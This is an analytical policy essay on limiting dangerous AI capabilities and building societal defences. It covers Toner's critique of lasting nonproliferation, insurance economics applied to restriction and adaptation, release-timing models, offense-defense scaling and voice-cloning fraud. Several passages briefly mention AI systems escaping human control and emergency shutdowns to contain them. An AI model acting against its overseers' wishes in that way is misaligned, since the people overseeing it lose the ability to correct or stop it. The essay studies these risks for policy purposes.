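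Adaptation has a small but definite place in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. In the April 2025 version, they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use", although Toner read the paper as a proposal to prevent proliferation indefinitely, and the controls it describes do look lasting. They see nonproliferation as giving policymakers time to harden critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. They suggest that policymakers may be more willing to pay for these measures once AI is a prominent public concern and has made the economy richer. This is a guess about politics, and they don't specify in the passage how much hardening would be enough to relax the controls.

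The plan also assumes that governments will co-operate. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even bitter rivals gain nothing from a terrorist group having a bioweapon. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* makes a similar case for co-operation between the United States and China, which build most of the leading models and host most of the largest computing clusters. That concentration makes it easier to control who builds the most advanced systems, but it helps less with controlling a capability once less advanced systems also have it.

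### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or use new diseases as weapons, that some people would try, that one success could be catastrophic, and that society isn't ready. But she rejects the conclusion that only a strict, lasting nonproliferation regime can deal with this danger.

Her objection rests on two opposing cost trends. Training the world's best model gets more expensive each year, while matching any level of performance gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. A policy with a *frontier target* applies to whichever models are most advanced at the time, while one with a *fixed-capability target* applies to any model with a particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, however old or small the model is.

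As an invented example, suppose the first model able to give such help costs $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds a year. After five years it is about $400,000. A regulator who started with a handful of companies to watch now has to watch thousands of firms, university departments and perhaps some wealthy hobbyists. Meanwhile, the frontier may have moved to models costing billions, which only a few companies can train. Preventing terrorist misuse requires a fixed-capability target, because a terrorist needs only a good enough model, not the best one.

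Toner makes the same point by adapting the comparison with nuclear weapons. She asks readers to imagine that each year a bomb needed less uranium, at a lower level of enrichment. Inspectors would start by monitoring a few large plants, but would eventually have to monitor anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology hasn't developed this way, but she writes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

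Her argument affects the parts of *Superintelligence Strategy* differently. Chip controls can limit how many organisations can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips in a frontier cluster, but they can't stop someone from running eight in a basement. Hendrycks says the aim is to keep rogue actors from getting *large* amounts of computing power, which is no longer enough once a dangerous model needs only a small amount. Better security can delay the theft of a model, but it can't prevent another developer from training an equivalent and releasing it.

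Some people reply that the newest models still matter most, because defenders who have them can protect everyone against attackers with older ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. But hospitals and others still have to adopt the resulting defences, so she treats building defences with the newest models as one use of the time before a capability spreads.

### What Toner would do with the time

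For cybersecurity, Toner suggests using the adaptation buffer to run a large programme that would warn critical infrastructure operators and help them change their practices. She would also offer incentives to build new defensive abilities into widely used software before attackers get the same abilities, and prepare plans for economic recovery after a major attack. Against biological threats, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing antivirals and vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease surveillance. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers the lists as sketches.

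Many of these measures don't involve AI, so they don't depend on AI helping defenders more than attackers. A mask, for example, protects its wearer whether or not the attacker had a better model. But these measures are slow to put in place because of constraints such as procurement, clinical trials and the number of trained staff at a water company. That is why Toner wants more time even though she thinks containment will fail.

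Toner suggests two ways to gain time to prepare defences. The first is limited, targeted nonproliferation. She values the friction that already exists when companies keep their newest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. The second is earlier warning. AI companies have begun to test how much their models help people with steps towards a biological weapon, and preparations can start sooner if a result is worrying. For a project that takes eighteen months, three months' more notice helps as much as a three-month delay, without restricting anyone's access. Based on such tests, Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer period for preparing had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

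Toner acknowledges that this approach could fail. If AI advances very quickly, several new kinds of attack could arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and international crises, and she thinks society's chances would then be poor. Even a single threat might leave too little time, or power companies might prove too hard to reform. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. This last case is especially difficult for her approach because there would be hardly any buffer. Holding back the next model wouldn't help, so society would have to rely on defences already in place.

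Her argument also leaves out loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against people's wishes and that people can't stop. Societies have long experience of adapting to criminals using new tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work in that case. Her objections to fixed-capability targets don't apply to limits on the frontier, and she thinks chip controls and ways of verifying an agreement between the United States and China may be useful for that purpose.

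Others have proposed much longer delays. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six authors, said that delay "gives society more time to prepare" and to solve the problems superintelligence would bring. Superintelligence is beyond the present frontier, so at first the limit would affect only a few developers. Over fourteen years, however, it would come to resemble a fixed-capability target, because more organisations could attempt the forbidden step each year if chips and training methods kept improving. The project's plan would address this by also slowing research, which is a much larger intervention than delaying a release.

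### Objections to buying time

*A temporary limit may become permanent.* An official who lifts a limit takes the blame if an attack follows, while few people notice the benefits lost by keeping it. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of extraordinary measures where they would stop. Toner herself notes that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to technological risk.

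One reply is to define the government's powers narrowly. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and that the government be able to block unsafe ones. He would limit that power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These limits cover what the government may act on, but none of the measures he lists has an end date. He also expects that governments may need more aggressive measures, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. That gives some support to critics who expect the powers to grow.

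His threshold also targets the frontier. If developers learn to produce the same hacking skill with less computing power, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and the government would have to lower it or let the model through. Toner's argument therefore suggests that, by default, a limit on a fixed capability is more likely to weaken over time than to become permanent. A government has to keep extending the limit for it to work. If the law expired on a set date, legislators would at least have to decide openly whether to renew it.

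*The time may go unused.* Delay disadvantages legitimate users from the first day, whether or not anybody builds defences. Toner responds that the work needs urgency and several ambitious projects, and that state and local governments, companies and individuals can all begin without waiting for an international agreement. With so many possible actors, the effort can survive one failure, but there may be nobody responsible for finishing it. Hendrycks and colleagues place their hope in richer and more worried governments. Amodei observes that Congress can take several years to act, in which time AI can change beyond recognition, so a buffer of a year or two could be over before a new law takes effect.

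This objection is hard to answer because it depends on what people do with the delay. It is easier to answer when the delay comes with a specific task. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gave selected organisations a model skilled at hacking so that they could repair their software first. Without such a task, a delay is useful only if somebody finds one.

*Enforcement may grow more invasive as it grows less effective.* This is Toner's own objection to lasting nonproliferation, and it follows from the falling cost of reaching a fixed capability. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that their controls apply to chip owners, data centres and AI companies, not ordinary people, and that an imperfect barrier still stops some attackers, as Anderljung and Hazell argue about toxins. Both replies hold for the first few years. After that, the controls must either extend to small computers and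 their owners or stop covering the models that terrorists would use. An imperfect barrier may still be worth having against a weapon that could kill millions, but every year it becomes harder to maintain and keeps fewer people out.

### How long should the limits last?

Toner suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation want something close to what she wants. When she presses them, they often mean delaying open releases by a year or two, stopping China from stealing American models, and giving defenders a head start. They also tend to worry at least as much about AI escaping human control as about terrorists, and expect progress to be so fast that the limits wouldn't need to last long. She thinks they talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable than an AI takeover, and that listeners then hear a demand for permanent, intrusive controls.

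Hendrycks and colleagues also come closer to Toner's view when they call nonproliferation impermanent. Both want to restrict dangerous capabilities for a time and use that time to stockpile protective equipment and strengthen infrastructure, among other things. But Toner has in mind a couple of years at most for a given capability. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, chip tracking and an international ban, which would take years to negotiate and set up and would hardly be worth the effort for so short a period.

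The difference would matter if time ran out before the defences were ready. Suppose that two years after a model first reaches the level of an expert virologist, the stockpiles are half full and the new antivirals are still in trials. Supporters of the ban on releasing such models would have good reason to extend it. In Toner's view, the extension would gain less time than the original ban did, because by then many more developers could train such a model, some of them in countries that had never agreed to the ban.

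## When do prevention and damage reduction replace each other, and when do they reinforce each other?

Economists have studied the choice between preventing a loss and limiting its size for more than fifty years, mostly for fires, thefts and illness. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) introduced the terms the field still uses. *Self-protection* is spending that lowers the probability of a loss, such as rewiring an old house to reduce the risk of fire. *Self-insurance* is spending that lowers the size of a loss, such as installing a sprinkler to limit what a fire destroys. *Market insurance* is the ordinary kind, in which a company covers some of the loss in return for a premium.

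In the basic set-up, a person with wealth W faces a probability p of losing an amount L. The person chooses how much to spend so as to get the highest expected utility, which is the average satisfaction over the two outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who spends an amount e on self-protection has an expected utility of

p(e)·u(W − e − L) + (1 − p(e))·u(W − e)

where u is the satisfaction that a given level of wealth brings. Spending on self-insurance leaves p alone and makes L smaller.

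Self-insurance, such as installing sprinklers to limit fire damage, works much like market insurance, because people give up some money when nothing goes wrong in order to have more when something does. Ehrlich and Becker found that the two are substitutes, so homeowners who can buy cheaper insurance will spend less on sprinklers. With self-protection, such as new wiring that makes a fire less likely, someone who has a fire anyway ends up poorer than a neighbour who had the same fire without paying for new wiring. Ehrlich and Becker found that self-protection and market insurance can be complements, even though one might expect insured people to take less care. Courbage (2001) still called this result surprising in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*.

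Whether insurance encourages or discourages prevention depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose a house worth 100 has a 10% chance of burning down, and new wiring that costs 3 would halve that chance. If the insurer covers the whole loss and charges exactly what it expects to pay out, rewiring lowers the premium from 10 to 5, so the owner gains 2. If the insurer charges 10 whatever the owner does, the owner spends 3 on wiring and saves nothing. A developer that doesn't pay for the harm its models cause has an equally weak reason to prevent it.

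Later economists applied these ideas to governments. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, counted the public safety net in American health care as an alternative to market insurance. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* examined countries that use both tools for their own security and found a previously unrecognised tendency towards misallocation.

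### Why each measure usually lowers the value of the other

For AI, restriction corresponds roughly to self-protection and adaptation to self-insurance. The match is imperfect because some adaptation, such as prosecuting criminals, also makes attacks less likely. A society that wanted the lowest expected cost would minimise

p(R)·D(A) + c(R) + k(A)

where R is the amount of restriction and A the amount of adaptation. The probability of a successful attack is p, and D is the damage it does. The costs of the two measures are c and k, and c includes the useful work that restriction prevents.

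Restriction and adaptation are substitutes here because the formula multiplies p by D. Cutting the probability by one percentage point lowers expected damage by one hundredth of D. Adaptation makes D smaller, so the same cut in probability prevents less damage. Restriction makes attacks rarer, so the same reduction in D also lowers expected damage by less. The second derivative of expected damage with respect to R and A is p′(R)·D′(A). Both factors are negative, so their product is positive, which means that each measure lowers the value of adding the other. Adaptation that stops some attacks altogether would add a third factor to the formula, and the measures would still be substitutes.

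Suppose restriction costs 3 and cuts the probability of an attack from 10% to 5%, while adaptation costs 2 and cuts the loss from an attack from 100 to 40.

| | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Cost of measures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Restriction only | 5% | 100 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Adaptation only | 10% | 40 | 4 | 2 | **6** |
| Both | 5% | 40 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

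Adaptation alone is the cheapest choice. Restriction would be worth its cost of 3 in a society without defences, where it saves 5, but it saves only 2 once the defences exist.

Two measures can be substitutes and still both be worth using. If restriction cost 1 instead of 3, the total with both measures would be 5, which is lower than with adaptation alone. Larger losses also favor using both. If every loss were ten times as large and the measures kept their original costs, the total would be 25 with both, 42 with adaptation alone and 53 with restriction alone.

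The word "complementary" caused the same confusion in climate economics. *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?* (Ingham, Ma and Ulph, 2013) notes that people call adaptation and mitigation (cutting emissions) complementary when they mean that it is usually best to use both, or that worse expected damage calls for more of both. Simple economic analysis supports those claims. In the technical sense, the two are complements if cheaper mitigation would make it best to do more of both. Across a range of models, the paper finds that they are in general substitutes, but can be complements in the special case where the cost of adaptation depends on the amount of mitigation. In the notation above, k(A) becomes k(A, R), and the second derivative gains a new term, which is negative if restriction makes extra adaptation cheaper. If that term is large enough to outweigh p′(R)·D′(A), the measures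 become complements.

### When defences need time

AI might fit that special case because restricting capabilities can give society more time to adapt. A hospital that has to replace its computer systems in three months will pay more, or get less for the same money, than one that has two years.

The example changes if the defences take a year to build and only restriction delays attackers that long. Without restriction, attackers then get the capability when the work has barely begun, so adaptation cuts the loss only to 85. Every other number in the example stays the same.

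| | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Cost of measures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Restriction only | 5% | 100 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Adaptation only | 10% | 85 | 8.5 | 2 | 10.5 |
| Both | 5% | 40 | 2 | 5 | **7** |

Adaptation alone is now worse than doing nothing, and combining it with restriction is best. Restriction saves 5 in a society that isn't building defences and 6.5 in one that is. Lead time has therefore turned the two measures from substitutes into complements, although neither measure's price has changed.

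When damage depends on restriction as well as adaptation, D(A) in the general formula becomes D(A, R), and the second derivative becomes p′·D_A + p·D_AR. Here D_A is the effect of adaptation on damage, and D_AR is the change in that effect as restriction increases. The first term is still positive, which pushes the measures toward being substitutes. The second term is negative if restriction makes adaptation more effective, and the measures are complements if it outweighs the first.

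The result depends on how much hurried defences reduce the loss. In the example, adaptation alone remains the best choice if hurried defences bring the loss below 50. Above 50, restriction is worth adding, although the two measures are still substitutes until the loss exceeds 70, when they become complements. An argument that defences need time can therefore justify a restriction even if it doesn't show that the measures are complements.

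The argument supports a temporary limit much better than a lasting one. Once the defences are ready, the loss is 40 with or without further restriction, so another year of restriction would save 2 and cost 3. By these numbers, the society should restrict the capability until its defences are ready and then lift the restriction, which is close to what Toner recommends.

It also matters that only restriction can provide the time. If an early warning gave people the same year to prepare, adaptation alone would again cost 6 and restriction would be unnecessary. If people spend the money but waste the year, so that the loss falls only to 85 even with restriction, the two together cost 9.25, which is worse than restriction alone. Finding out whether real delays have led to better defences requires evidence that a formula can't provide.

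Adaptation can also help restriction by reducing the harm that restriction causes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) deals with incidents in which people lose control of an AI system and may have to contain it with drastic measures that are themselves harmful. The paper recommends resilience that limits both the harm from the AI and the harm from the containment. It argues that leaders will be more willing to take bold action if they know that society can survive it.

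Suppose an emergency shutdown of AI systems halves the probability of disaster, as restriction did above, but costs 8 in a country where hospitals and banks cannot work without AI. The shutdown alone then brings the total cost to 13, which is worse than doing nothing. If the 2 spent on adaptation also pays for backup systems that cut the cost of a shutdown to 1, adaptation and a shutdown together bring the total to 5, less than any other choice. The government would be right to reject the shutdown without these backups, but they make it worth using. The example supports preparing before an emergency. It has little bearing on routine limits on release, because their main cost is lost access, which backup systems would hardly change.

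### Losses that nobody can repair

In an expected-cost calculation, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 10. Many people would pay far more than 10 to avoid that risk, especially if the loss would ruin them. But a catastrophe can change the result even for someone who considers only expected cost.

We can add a one-in-1,000 chance of a loss of 10,000 to the original example, in which defences need no lead time. Restriction halves this chance, and no defence reduces the damage. This adds 10 to each total without restriction and 5 to each total with it, so the total is 16 for adaptation alone, 13 for restriction alone and 12 for both together. Good defences still remove much of restriction's value against ordinary attacks, but none of its value against the catastrophe. A government that measured only how far defences had reduced the damage from the average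 attack could easily drop a limit that was still worth keeping.

Money is also a poor remedy for some losses. The economists Cook and Graham pointed out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers things with a market price, and that there was no similar theory for things with no perfect substitute. An insurance payout can almost fully compensate the owner of an ordinary house for a fire, but not the family of someone who dies in it. Compensation funds and insurance therefore do less to reduce D for a biological attack than for a financial scam. Restriction keeps more of its value in the biological case, as do defences that prevent harm to people, such as masks and vaccines.

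Releasing open weights is irreversible, so keeping them private for another year has a value that a single-period calculation leaves out. Suppose the defences in the original example are finished but untested, with an even chance of preventing all damage and an even chance of cutting the loss only to 80. The average loss is 40, so restriction still appears to save 2 a year and cost 3. Suppose also that another year of testing would show how good the defences are. Restricting the model during that year has a net cost of 1. If the defences turn out to be good, the developer releases the model. If they turn out to be poor, the society keeps the restriction, which saves 4 a year and costs 3. The expected gain is 0.5 a year from then on, so two more years offset the net cost of the delay. If the developer could withdraw the model, it could release it without waiting and take it back if the defences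 failed.

In climate policy, irreversibility can make adaptation and mitigation complements. *Implications of a lowered damage trajectory for mitigation* treats cutting emissions as a large one-off decision made while future damage is uncertain. Adaptation lowers the expected damage, which weakens the case for cutting emissions, but it can also make the damage less variable, which lowers the value of waiting for more information. (The abstract has these two effects the other way round, but its conclusion makes sense only in this order.) If the effect on waiting is strong enough, better adaptation leads to more mitigation. The result doesn't carry over to open-weight AI models, where the irreversible step is releasing the weights and waiting means keeping them restricted. Defences that made the outcome of release more predictable would tend to bring the release forward.

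### Budgets, doubts and weak points

Measures that reinforce each other may still compete for money. In the lead-time example, a society with a budget of 3 can't afford both, so its best option is to restrict and build no defences, for a total of 8. With another 2, it could do both and lower the total to 7. For AI, the two measures draw only partly on the same money, since their costs fall largely on different people. The supply of skilled people may be a tighter limit, because someone who can test a model for dangerous hacking skills could instead be repairing a hospital's software.

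*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) concludes that it is usually best to invest substantially in all three layers of protection: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that some people survive and rebuild. A threat has to get through every layer to cause extinction, so the chance of extinction is a product of three probabilities. *Defense in depth*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that halving any one of these probabilities therefore halves the total risk, however large or small that probability was to begin with.

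This is compatible with the finding that measures whose effects multiply are substitutes, because the two results apply to different decisions. Suppose a society faces a 10% risk. Halving it removes five percentage points and halving it again removes two and a half, so improving one layer lowers the absolute value of improving the others. That matters to a society deciding how much to spend, because at some point the remaining risk isn't worth the price of reducing it. A society with a fixed budget only has to decide where the next pound will cut the risk by the largest percentage. If the first improvements to each layer are the cheapest, it should spread the money across layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' reasoning therefore suits extinction, where almost any reduction in risk is worth paying for, better than phishing, where a society may sensibly accept the remaining risk.

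Uncertainty is another common reason for doing both, but it is weaker than it seems. Suppose adaptation in the original example might do nothing at all. Doing both is never the cheapest option, however likely that failure is. Adaptation alone is cheapest until the chance of failure reaches one in three. Beyond that, restriction alone is cheapest, because the defences are no longer worth their cost.

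Combining the measures is more attractive if they fail on different occasions. Suppose each has a one-in-five chance of failing. If they always fail together, the chance that society has no protection is one in five. If the failures are independent, it is one in 25, and if one measure always works when the other fails, it is zero. The sudden advance in hacking technique that Toner worries about would defeat both a limit on new releases and any unfinished defences, while a leak would defeat only the limit.

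The benefit of partly finished defences also depends on how attackers choose their targets. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the defender's need to guard every route as one reason for great care before an open release. Suppose the defences in the example are upgrades at ten power companies, and nine have finished. If attackers choose a company at random, the average loss has already fallen from 100 to 46, which is most of the possible benefit. If they find the weakest company, the loss stays at 100 until that company finishes its upgrade, when it falls to 40.

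In the weakest-company case, half-built defences give no protection, so a restriction that ends a month too early may achieve nothing either. Lead time and defence are therefore strong complements until the defences are complete. This assumption is extreme. Attackers often don't know which target is weakest, and some defences work even when others lack them. A mask, for example, helps the person who wears it even if a neighbour has none. The same restriction could thus be essential for a power grid, where one failure can spread, and much less important for a threat that strikes people one by one.

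### Formal models of AI

Very few formal models apply this economics to AI. The closest ones date from 2026, and none of the four below lets a government choose both how far to restrict a capability and how much to spend on society's defences. Modellers also have little data to work with, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on how offensive and defensive AI capabilities interact as limited.

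Most of the economics of AI risk doesn't address the choice between prevention and damage reduction. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reviews models of how much existential risk to accept in return for growth, how research produces protective technology, and how fast to adopt AI while society is still learning about its harms. The paper's own model is about how to pace development when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. In that model, safety research and building more capable AI share a budget of computing power, but protection comes from knowledge about AI safety, and the model doesn't include adaptation in places like hospitals and power grids.

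*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) is closer to Ehrlich and Becker. The owner of an AI system can pay to find weaknesses before attackers do, which prevents break-ins, and can pay for faster repair, which shortens them. The attacker sees these investments and then decides how hard to look for a way in. Depending on the costs, the owner does best to fund neither, one or both. Faster repair can also deter attacks, because a shorter break-in is worth less to the attacker.

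Both of these investments are defences, so the result doesn't cover limits on AI capabilities. But it points to an effect the expected-cost formula leaves out, which is that adaptation lowers p as well as D if attackers lose interest when there is less to gain. Suppose the defences in the original example also halved the number of attacks. Adaptation alone would then cost 4, and adding restriction would save only 1 more. So good defences against thieves may replace restriction more completely than the formula implies. Terrorists who want to do as much damage as possible may respond differently, perhaps by moving to an undefended target.

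The other two models deal with time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a race between a defender and an attacker over software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and release a patch, and wait for users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw, or work backwards from the published patch, and build an exploit. A developer decides when each side gets a new AI model that speeds up these steps.

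The defender gains almost nothing when both sides get a stronger AI model at once. Moving both from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to the far stronger Claude Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left the defender's welfare nearly unchanged. Both sides work faster, but users don't install patches any faster, so an attacker who is ready earlier has longer to do damage. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender first, while the attacker still had the previous model, lowered the frequency of attacks to 0.26 and clearly improved the defender's welfare. Withholding it from everyone gave the defender no such lead, so in this analysis restriction supports defence only when it applies to attackers but not defenders.

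These figures depend on estimates that Landolt and colleagues obtained from five experts simulated by a language model. In the analysis, the attacker also has no other source for an equally good AI model during the head start, and users always take nine weeks to install a repair. This leaves out investment in faster installation, the kind of adaptation that might make the head start less necessary.

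Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops the assumption that attackers have to wait. Well-funded adversaries may steal a model, copy it through its outputs or use a foreign one, and they may manage this sooner than defenders with little money. A head start is useful only if the chosen defenders have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey puts the probability of that at

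μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where τ is the length of the head start in years. Defenders need 1/μ years on average to put their protection in place, and adversaries need 1/λ years on average to find a substitute. If defenders need two years and adversaries three months, a one-year head start has an 11% chance of success. Making it last forever would barely help, because the chance can never exceed one in nine. With the rates that Commey uses as a baseline, about five months for defenders and a little over a year for adversaries, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time.

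Differentiating the formula shows that, at least for this probability, delay and defensive speed are complements when the head start τ is shorter than 1/μ, the average time defenders need, and substitutes when it is longer. Faster defenders raise the value of a slightly longer head start in the first case and lower it in the second. If the head start is very short, slow defenders would miss the deadline even with an extra week, while faster ones might make it. If it is long, fast defenders have usually finished already and do not need the extra week.

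Commey then compares four policies: keeping the model behind controlled access, giving selected defenders a head start before release, releasing the weights with safeguards, and releasing them with hardly any. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of assumed values for thirteen inputs, including the harm from an irreversible release. Each policy was best in some combinations. Releasing with safeguards was best in 27% of combinations where wider participation added least to defence, and in 60% of those where it added most. Controlled access was best in 3% of combinations with the least casual misuse, and in 38% of those with the most.

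In Commey's model, productive defenders strengthen the case for openness, as supporters of open weights say, and widespread misuse strengthens the case for control. Controlled access was the best policy in 8% of combinations of inputs when Commey kept them within narrow ranges, and in 32% when the ranges were wide. Commey makes clear that these percentages reflect the chosen assumptions and are not probabilities.

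## What decides whether defences can keep pace with a harm?

Economic models take as given how much damage a defence prevents and how soon it is ready. Both vary a lot between harms, so defences might replace a limit on AI for one harm but be almost useless for another. Six criteria help to estimate these quantities, and people can check most of the criteria, at least roughly, before a capability spreads.

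### Six criteria

*Speed* compares the time defenders need to protect most of the people at risk with the time attackers need to start using a new capability. The defenders' time runs until the protection is in use, which may be long after somebody invents it. An email provider can change its spam filter for every customer in an afternoon, while a hospital may take years to replace a scanner that runs on insecure software.

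Whether defences can keep pace depends partly on *shared use*, which is whether defenders benefit from the same capability as attackers. A model that finds software flaws can also help the software's owners, but a model that makes fake nude images from photographs of women doesn't help the women pictured.

The *number of actors* matters because a defence that depends on a few companies is easier to organise, provided those companies have a reason to act. A browser maker can protect hundreds of millions of people with one update. If the only defence is to distrust phone calls from relatives, millions of people have to remember to do that under pressure.

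*Reversibility* is how much of the harm people can undo, and how fast. Money is easier to replace than privacy or health.

The *harm from one success* determines how many attacks a defence can acceptably let through. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a year and defences stop 99.9% of them, so ten succeed. If each success costs a victim $5,000, the yearly loss is $50,000, and few people would give up a useful technology to avoid it. If each success kills 1,000 people, the same defences have failed, because 10,000 people die every year.

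*Detection and tracing* covers how many attacks victims notice, how soon they notice them, and how often anyone identifies the attacker. Victims can't repair damage they haven't noticed, and the threat of punishment does little to deter attackers who expect to stay anonymous.

Adding these criteria up into a single score would be misleading. Slow defences may be tolerable against a minor, reversible harm, but society can't rely on trial and error when a harm is enormous and permanent. The criteria also affect each other. Quick detection makes losses from fraud more reversible, because a bank that hears about a fraud within the hour may still be able to freeze the money.

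### When both sides invest more

The balance can also change as AI improves, even if attackers and defenders improve equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides put more into a conflict. One of their examples is the search for *zero days*, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. If the attacker spends A units and the defender D, the number of zero days the attacker can expect to find is

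min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of zero days an attacker can expect is the number of flaws the attacker finds, multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each unit of effort finds one. If both sides spend two units, the attacker expects 1.6 zero days. The number rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten.

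As attackers and defenders both search more for flaws, the attacker at first finds more to exploit, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Eventually the defender finds nearly everything the attacker does. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. They expect it in ground invasions too, because a small defending army leaves gaps along a border that a large one can fill.

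The value of a restriction therefore depends on where attackers and defenders are on this curve. A limit that kept both at five units of effort would keep the program at its most exposed point. If the limit kept only attackers at five while defenders increased their effort to eight, the expected number of zero days would fall to one.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and it omits the time users take to install repairs. If programmers add flaws faster than defenders find them, defenders never reach the safe end of the curve. Better tools might also help defenders sooner than the formula implies. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that attackers and defenders using highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws, which favours the defender.

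A conflict reaches the defensive part of the curve only if defenders can cover every point of attack and full cover actually stops the attack. Missile attacks on a warship probably don't meet these conditions, because every interceptor might miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If both sides fire twice as many missiles and interceptors, twice as many missiles are likely to hit. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and pathogens to later work. Their conditions suggest that a firm will struggle to protect itself from phishing by training staff, since someone will always be new or tired, but may do better by checking every payment. They also suggest that sexual images have no defensive phase, since no amount of spending makes a finished picture harmless to the person in it.

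A more hopeful argument is that the balance between offence and defence has rarely changed much. Maxwell Tabarrok makes a version of this argument using long-run death rates in conflict. In response, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* accepts that the lack of a clear trend is interesting, but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. For example, few people may die in a period when attack is very easy if every government fears retaliation.

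### A harm that no ordinary defence could match

In the extreme case, defences would be at a disadvantage on nearly every criterion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Any good science student could eventually have worked out the method. Governments could not have removed the ingredients from circulation in time, and nothing could have protected a city.

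Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The danger comes from three features of today's world: states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states co-operate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

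He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this last group, which would be over 8,000 people today. The threat of punishment wouldn't deter them. Halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let each of them kill a million people or a billion.

Adaptation fails in this case, but so does ordinary restriction, since withholding a model is useless once the method is public and the materials are widely available. Bostrom's general solution is policing that can intercept almost anyone, together with much stronger global governance. He illustrates the policing with a device worn around everyone's neck that sends video and sound to AI systems, which look for suspicious behaviour. He also suggests slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first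 or the gap is as short as possible. This suggestion is much closer than the policing to Toner's proposal to use the time before a capability spreads.

The main objection is that the remedy could be worse than the risk. A state able to watch everybody could also crush any opposition, and a bad government with that power might be impossible to remove. Bostrom acknowledges that he says almost nothing about such downsides and that an overall judgement would have to include them. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

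The hypothesis also doesn't identify which technology, if any, would be this dangerous. It gives a reason to check whether new capabilities would allow attacks that take few resources, do enormous damage and have no defence, but very little reason to restrict capabilities that don't meet all three conditions.

### Impersonation fraud

In impersonation fraud, a criminal pretends to be someone the victim trusts and asks for money. AI can now copy a voice or a face well enough to fool people who know the real one. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a video call with AI-made fakes of colleagues.

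A defence against voice-cloning fraud can work without recognising the fake voice, because the criminal still needs a payment. The employee can ring the supposed caller back on a number the firm already has. The bank can check whether the name on the receiving account matches the name the customer typed, or hold a large payment to a new recipient for a day. These checks work equally well against perfect and clumsy imitations, so they stay useful as voice-copying models improve. However, a bank that delays suspicious payments will also delay some house purchases.

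A fairly small number of banks can apply such checks to all their customers, and regulators can give them a reason to do so. In October 2024 Britain's payments regulator began requiring banks to refund most individuals whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The criminal may still have the money, so the refund shifts the loss to the banks without reducing the total loss to society. But both banks, including the one that opened the criminal's account, now save money whenever they stop a fraud.

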